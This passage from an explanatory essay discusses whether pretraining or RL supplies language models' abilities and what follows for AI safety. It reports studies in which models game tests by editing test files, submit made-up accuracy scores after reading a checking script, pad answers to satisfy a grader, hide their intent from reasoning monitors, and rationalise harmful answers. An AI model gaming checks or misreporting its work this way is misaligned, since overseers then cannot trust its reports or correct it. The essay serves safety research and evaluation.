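With few turns, RL gave no advantage. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both models in identical situations on the grid puzzle and the programming task and compared their next actions. The RL-trained model chose the better action in fewer than half of these situations, but in about two thirds of those that followed a mistake. When both models continued from the same mistakes, the RL-trained one solved the programming task 38.5% of the time and the other 22.9%. This directly supports the argument that RL teaches agents to recover from errors, which an agent with few turns has no chance to do.

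It also suggests how RL can enlarge the set of tasks a model can solve without any single step being new. The starting model assigned the RL-trained agent's individual terminal actions almost as high a probability as its own. Over a complete successful run, however, the probabilities under the two models differed by an average factor of $e^{228}$. That number exaggerates the difference in ability because it covers the exact wording of the reasoning as well as the actions, and many other wordings would have worked equally well. Even so, small differences at each step compound over a long task.

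Zhu and colleagues removed much of the weakness at low turn limits by varying the limit during training. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the programming task from 29.2% to 38.1% when it had a quarter of the turns, and did not lower its score when it had all of them. Which tasks an agent can solve after RL therefore depends partly on the conditions it trained under.

No comparable test on an agent the size of the leading commercial models appears to have been published. The largest models in Yue and colleagues' study had 32 billion parameters and answered in a single turn. RL might add less to a larger model because the model can already solve more tasks, or it might add more because the model succeeds often enough on hard tasks for RL to reinforce those successes.

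### Telling a new ability from a rare one

Retesting the disputed tasks would improve the evidence with the least extra compute. Zhai and colleagues made 64,000 search attempts with each model. Giving the starting model 3,000 fresh attempts at each of the five questions it had failed would take 15,000 more, and would detect almost any success rate above 0.1%. The original attempts can't be reused because these questions were selected for the model's failures, some of which may have been bad luck. The RL-trained model needs the same retest because its success may also have been luck.

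The starting model should also be tested with the best prompt, temperature and sampling method available, since it may solve a task under one setting that it fails under another. In Karan and Du's results, changing the sampling method alone raised the MATH500 score by more than 20 points.

For a long task, even 3,000 failures by the starting model would not settle whether RL added a new ability, because a successful run can be that rare even when the starting model already takes every step in it. A better test is to replay a successful run by the RL-trained model step by step and have the starting model try the next step from each position. A step it never takes, in thousands of tries and under every setting, may be new. The starting model may have another way to get the same result, so other routes need checking too.

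Even then, the model might have learned the step from an overlooked page in its pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue could rule that out for their small model, but nobody can rule it out for a commercial web agent doing a task on a popular shopping site.

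## What the answer changes for AI safety

Byrnes cares where a model's abilities come from partly because he expects the source to affect how the model behaves. Other people in AI safety have drawn conclusions from where abilities come from about how long anyone will be able to read models' reasoning, whether safety research has sped up AI, and how to test a model before release.

### Motives

RL strengthens whatever raises the score, so Byrnes expects a model that gets its abilities from RL to pursue a high score ruthlessly. He expects a model that gets them by imitating people to behave more like people, faults included. His example is Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which was hostile in a recognisably human way and which he believes had no RL. He thinks current models have some niceness from imitation and that RLVR dilutes it. He doesn't know how quickly, but he considers it a bad sign that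 a comparatively small amount of RLVR has already caused ruthless behaviour.

The commenter who pointed out how short an RL program can be worried that goals may take as little information to specify as a learning algorithm. Pretraining could then supply nearly all of a model's information while RL determines what the model tries to do. The commenter wasn't reassured by human text either, since it includes sociopaths' notebooks and stories about deliberately strange aliens, and RL might amplify any of it. Byrnes replied that pretraining also supplies goals of a sort. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model has tools, text like that can lead to action. But he admitted that he couldn't work out from first principles how fast RL dilutes the niceness learned in pretraining.

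In his 2023 defence of RLHF, Christiano expected simple versions of the method to run into difficulties because the consequences of a model's actions are hard to evaluate, and some things "look fine but are actually bad". RLHF could reward such behaviour even if pretraining supplied almost all of the model's ability.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is less pessimistic than Byrnes. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that RL tasks would last a week or a month at most. He expects a model that learns to cheat on them to grab whatever reward it can within that time. Taking over the world would require much longer-term goals, and he knows of no convincing argument that RL produces those by default, though he thinks it might.

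### Cheating before and after RL

Reward hacking is when a model earns a reward without doing the intended task. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Countdown-Code* with a simple arithmetic game. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test. It can solve the problem or edit either file so that the test passes. Training rewarded the model only for passing the test and for correct formatting, while the researchers separately checked whether the answer was right.

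When eight instruction-tuned models were trained with RL, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the game. The six were then fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, roughly 190 (1.2%) of which cheated. The models still hardly ever cheated after this step. But when RL followed, Qwen2.5 7B ended up cheating 96% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed honest throughout.

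A short calculation shows why RL can have this effect. Suppose cheating always passes the test and an honest attempt passes with probability $h$. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage of the cheating attempts exceeds that of the honest ones by

$$\frac{1-h}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the model cheats in 1% of attempts, the difference is 0.33 when 90% of honest attempts succeed and 2.9 when 10% do. RL therefore pushes the model towards cheating more strongly on harder tasks. But RL can't reinforce cheating if the model never tries it.

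In this experiment, the model first picked up cheating through imitation, and RL then made it habitual. That doesn't quite fit Byrnes's division, in which imitation is the safer source. He could answer that o4-mini had itself been trained with RL, so by his rule for distillation, its cheating counts as a product of RL.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) also found that the starting model matters. It used RL to train models on science questions, with another model grading each answer against a list of criteria. Before RL, one model had learned to imitate answers that a teacher wrote to satisfy those criteria. Another had trained by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the student on the student's own attempts. After RL, a keyword search flagged phrases such as claims to have met the criteria in 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the second's. When the researchers told the grader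 to give no credit for such claims, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether teaching a model good conduct before RL prevents it from learning to cheat. They trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then ran RL on coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating. Without the constitution, RL raised the cheating rate on one set of impossible coding problems from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat on such problems. But on short writing tasks unlike those used in RL, they cheated less than the ordinary model did after the same RL. This looks like the dilution Byrnes describes, with the earlier training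 having the most lasting effect on tasks far from those that RL rewarded.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared finished models on tasks they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. One task was to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the model, and submitted made-up scores with an empty file. The table shows how often four of the 13 models took such shortcuts.

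| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The two DeepSeek models had the same pretraining, so the difference between them must come from later training. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by running RL directly on the base model, whereas V3's later training was mainly supervised fine-tuning. That fine-tuning may have made V3 less likely to take shortcuts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to RL, and Thaman calls it observational for this reason. Thaman describes RL as one part of Claude Opus 4.5's broader training process, and that model took almost no shortcuts, so RL evidently doesn't have to produce a model that cheats often.

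Together, the experiments suggest that a model's motives depend only weakly on which training stage supplied most of its ability. They depend more on which behavior is rewarded and on whether the starting model ever tries to cheat. For example, Qwen2.5 7B learned arithmetic and Python before RL, and a few hundred steps of RL made it cheat almost every time.

### Readable reasoning

Developers often use another model to read an AI's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. Shah expects this to remain useful for longer than many people in the field expect. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can do only a limited number of computing steps in sequence before they output a token. Hard problems take more steps than that, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Shah expects developers to keep the transformer design because it makes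 pretraining efficient by running much of the computation in parallel.

That explains why the model must write something. People can read what it writes because pretraining leaves models, in Shah's phrase, "born speaking English". He thinks RL is far too inefficient to create a new reasoning language that people couldn't decipher with a decent amount of effort. He acknowledged that no theorem rules this out, and his median guess was that monitoring would last another four or five years.

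Shah treats pretraining's large role as evidence that reasoning is readable, and Byrnes makes the reverse inference. Each argument needs its own evidence, because using one to support the other would be circular.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that what developers spend on each stage also matters. If RL accounts for most of the cost, developers have less reason to keep a design that suits pretraining. They might switch to one that does more of its reasoning internally, even if pretraining still supplied most of the ability. Byrnes agreed that a change in training methods could end readable reasoning.

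Readable reasoning can also leave out important information. In Thaman's tests, the models that showed their reasoning gave no justification for 28% of the shortcuts they took. Training can make such omissions more likely. Khursheed and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that monitoring coding agents' written reasoning catches far more reward hacking than monitoring their actions alone. But training models against such a monitor taught them to hide their intent.

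Reasoning can mislead even when it mentions the relevant facts. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues used RL to reward models for answering harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems. The models trained on the constitution preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. One argued that a shiv (an improvised knife) was "just a small weapon". In the coding experiment, monitors also caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' cheating.

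Whether models keep reasoning in a human language depends quite heavily on how much of their capability comes from pretraining, but what developers reward and penalise has much more influence on whether they write down everything that matters.

### Whether safety research speeds up AI

If supervised training on good dialogues would have produced a chatbot nearly as good as RLHF did, the researchers who developed RLHF did little to speed up AI. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought the benefits were larger, because researchers need to solve basic alignment problems before they can make much progress on harder ones.

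Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He thought ChatGPT had brought advanced AI closer by 8 to 16 weeks, while Christiano put the effect of its release at 1 to 4 weeks.

Habryka and Christiano's disagreement is only partly about where ChatGPT's quality came from. Even if RLHF deserved exactly half the credit, its share would be four to eight weeks on Habryka's estimate and at most two weeks on Christiano's. They also differ on other questions, including how much extra money speeds up research and whether someone else would soon have done the same work. Christiano was confident that somebody would have developed RLHF. Habryka pointed out that, apart from OpenAI, the only capabilities-focused company to have set up its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which had many of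 the same people. InstructGPT's 73% preference rate over supervised training supports Habryka on quality, but it doesn't measure effects on investment or timing.

Jacob Hilton, who led the WebGPT project, said he aimed to explore how to make models truthful and how to supervise them on tasks that people find hard to check. Habryka called the project approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet", and thought that was about the worst direction AI research could take for immediate risks. He feared that others would follow OpenAI in training models in settings where acting independently is rewarded and actions have lasting side effects, though he didn't consider WebGPT itself dangerous.

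Hilton had already argued that more capable models need less access to the outside world to cause harm, so restrictions on that access would have to be severe to make much difference, and would greatly hinder research. He preferred to discover risky behaviour while the stakes were low, though he wanted researchers to think carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects. Habryka thought this sounded like giving up on a precaution because it was inconvenient.

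Christiano sided with Hilton. He thought the main danger came from making models smarter, and that less intelligent models with more access were safer than smarter ones with less. He also noted that WebGPT's rewards came from people's judgements of its answers and browsing, not from long-term effects on the internet. He put WebGPT's share of the risk from OpenAI's activities below 0.1%, while Habryka thought 1% was a more reasonable baseline.

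WebGPT's results weaken Habryka's description of the project, since the model learned to browse mainly from demonstrations and the best version used no RL. His concern applies better to later agents that earn rewards for completing web tasks. In WorkArena, one agent's homepage link later confused other agents, which is a small example of the side effects he had in mind. But the dispute was mainly about whether internet access or intelligence is the greater danger, and knowing which training stage supplies an agent's ability would not resolve that.

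### Testing and release

If fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, testing a base model with simple prompts can seriously underestimate what it can do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' half-kilobyte program for Olmo 3 shows that a very small change can be enough to bring out these abilities, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can make a similar change. Before releasing weights, a developer should therefore test the model with good prompts and some fine-tuning, and allow many attempts at tasks where a user could check the results and discard the failures.

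A refusal is also poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, 60 steps of RL raised the ordinary model's rate of harmful answers to the reworded requests from 8% to 82%.

If RL creates new abilities or habits, tests from before RL can miss them. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, a test just after supervised fine-tuning would have found almost no cheating, yet the models that later cheated learned to do so within 100 steps of RL. The training reward wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it kept rising while the models solved fewer problems honestly. Developers need to test repeatedly during RL, using a measure of success that training doesn't reward. They should also include tasks harder than those they expect from users, since all 13 of Thaman's models took shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks.

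Shah distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Shah expects capability to grow fairly smoothly with computing power and labour, so a new model is unlikely to be far more capable than its developers expect. But small changes in post-training can greatly affect how a model behaves, and he wants developers to check for present-day harms, such as inciting violence, before every launch.

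Some precautions make sense wherever the ability comes from. Thaman protected the checking scripts, removed access to files the task didn't require and verified each step. This cut the rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

The source of capability matters most when a developer decides whether to release a model's weights. A company that offers only a finished product can test that product, whether its abilities came from pretraining or RL fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, other people can continue the training. Many of them could bring out a dangerous ability that needs only a little fine-tuning, but far fewer could if it takes a long RL run, which requires suitable practice tasks and a great deal of computing power.
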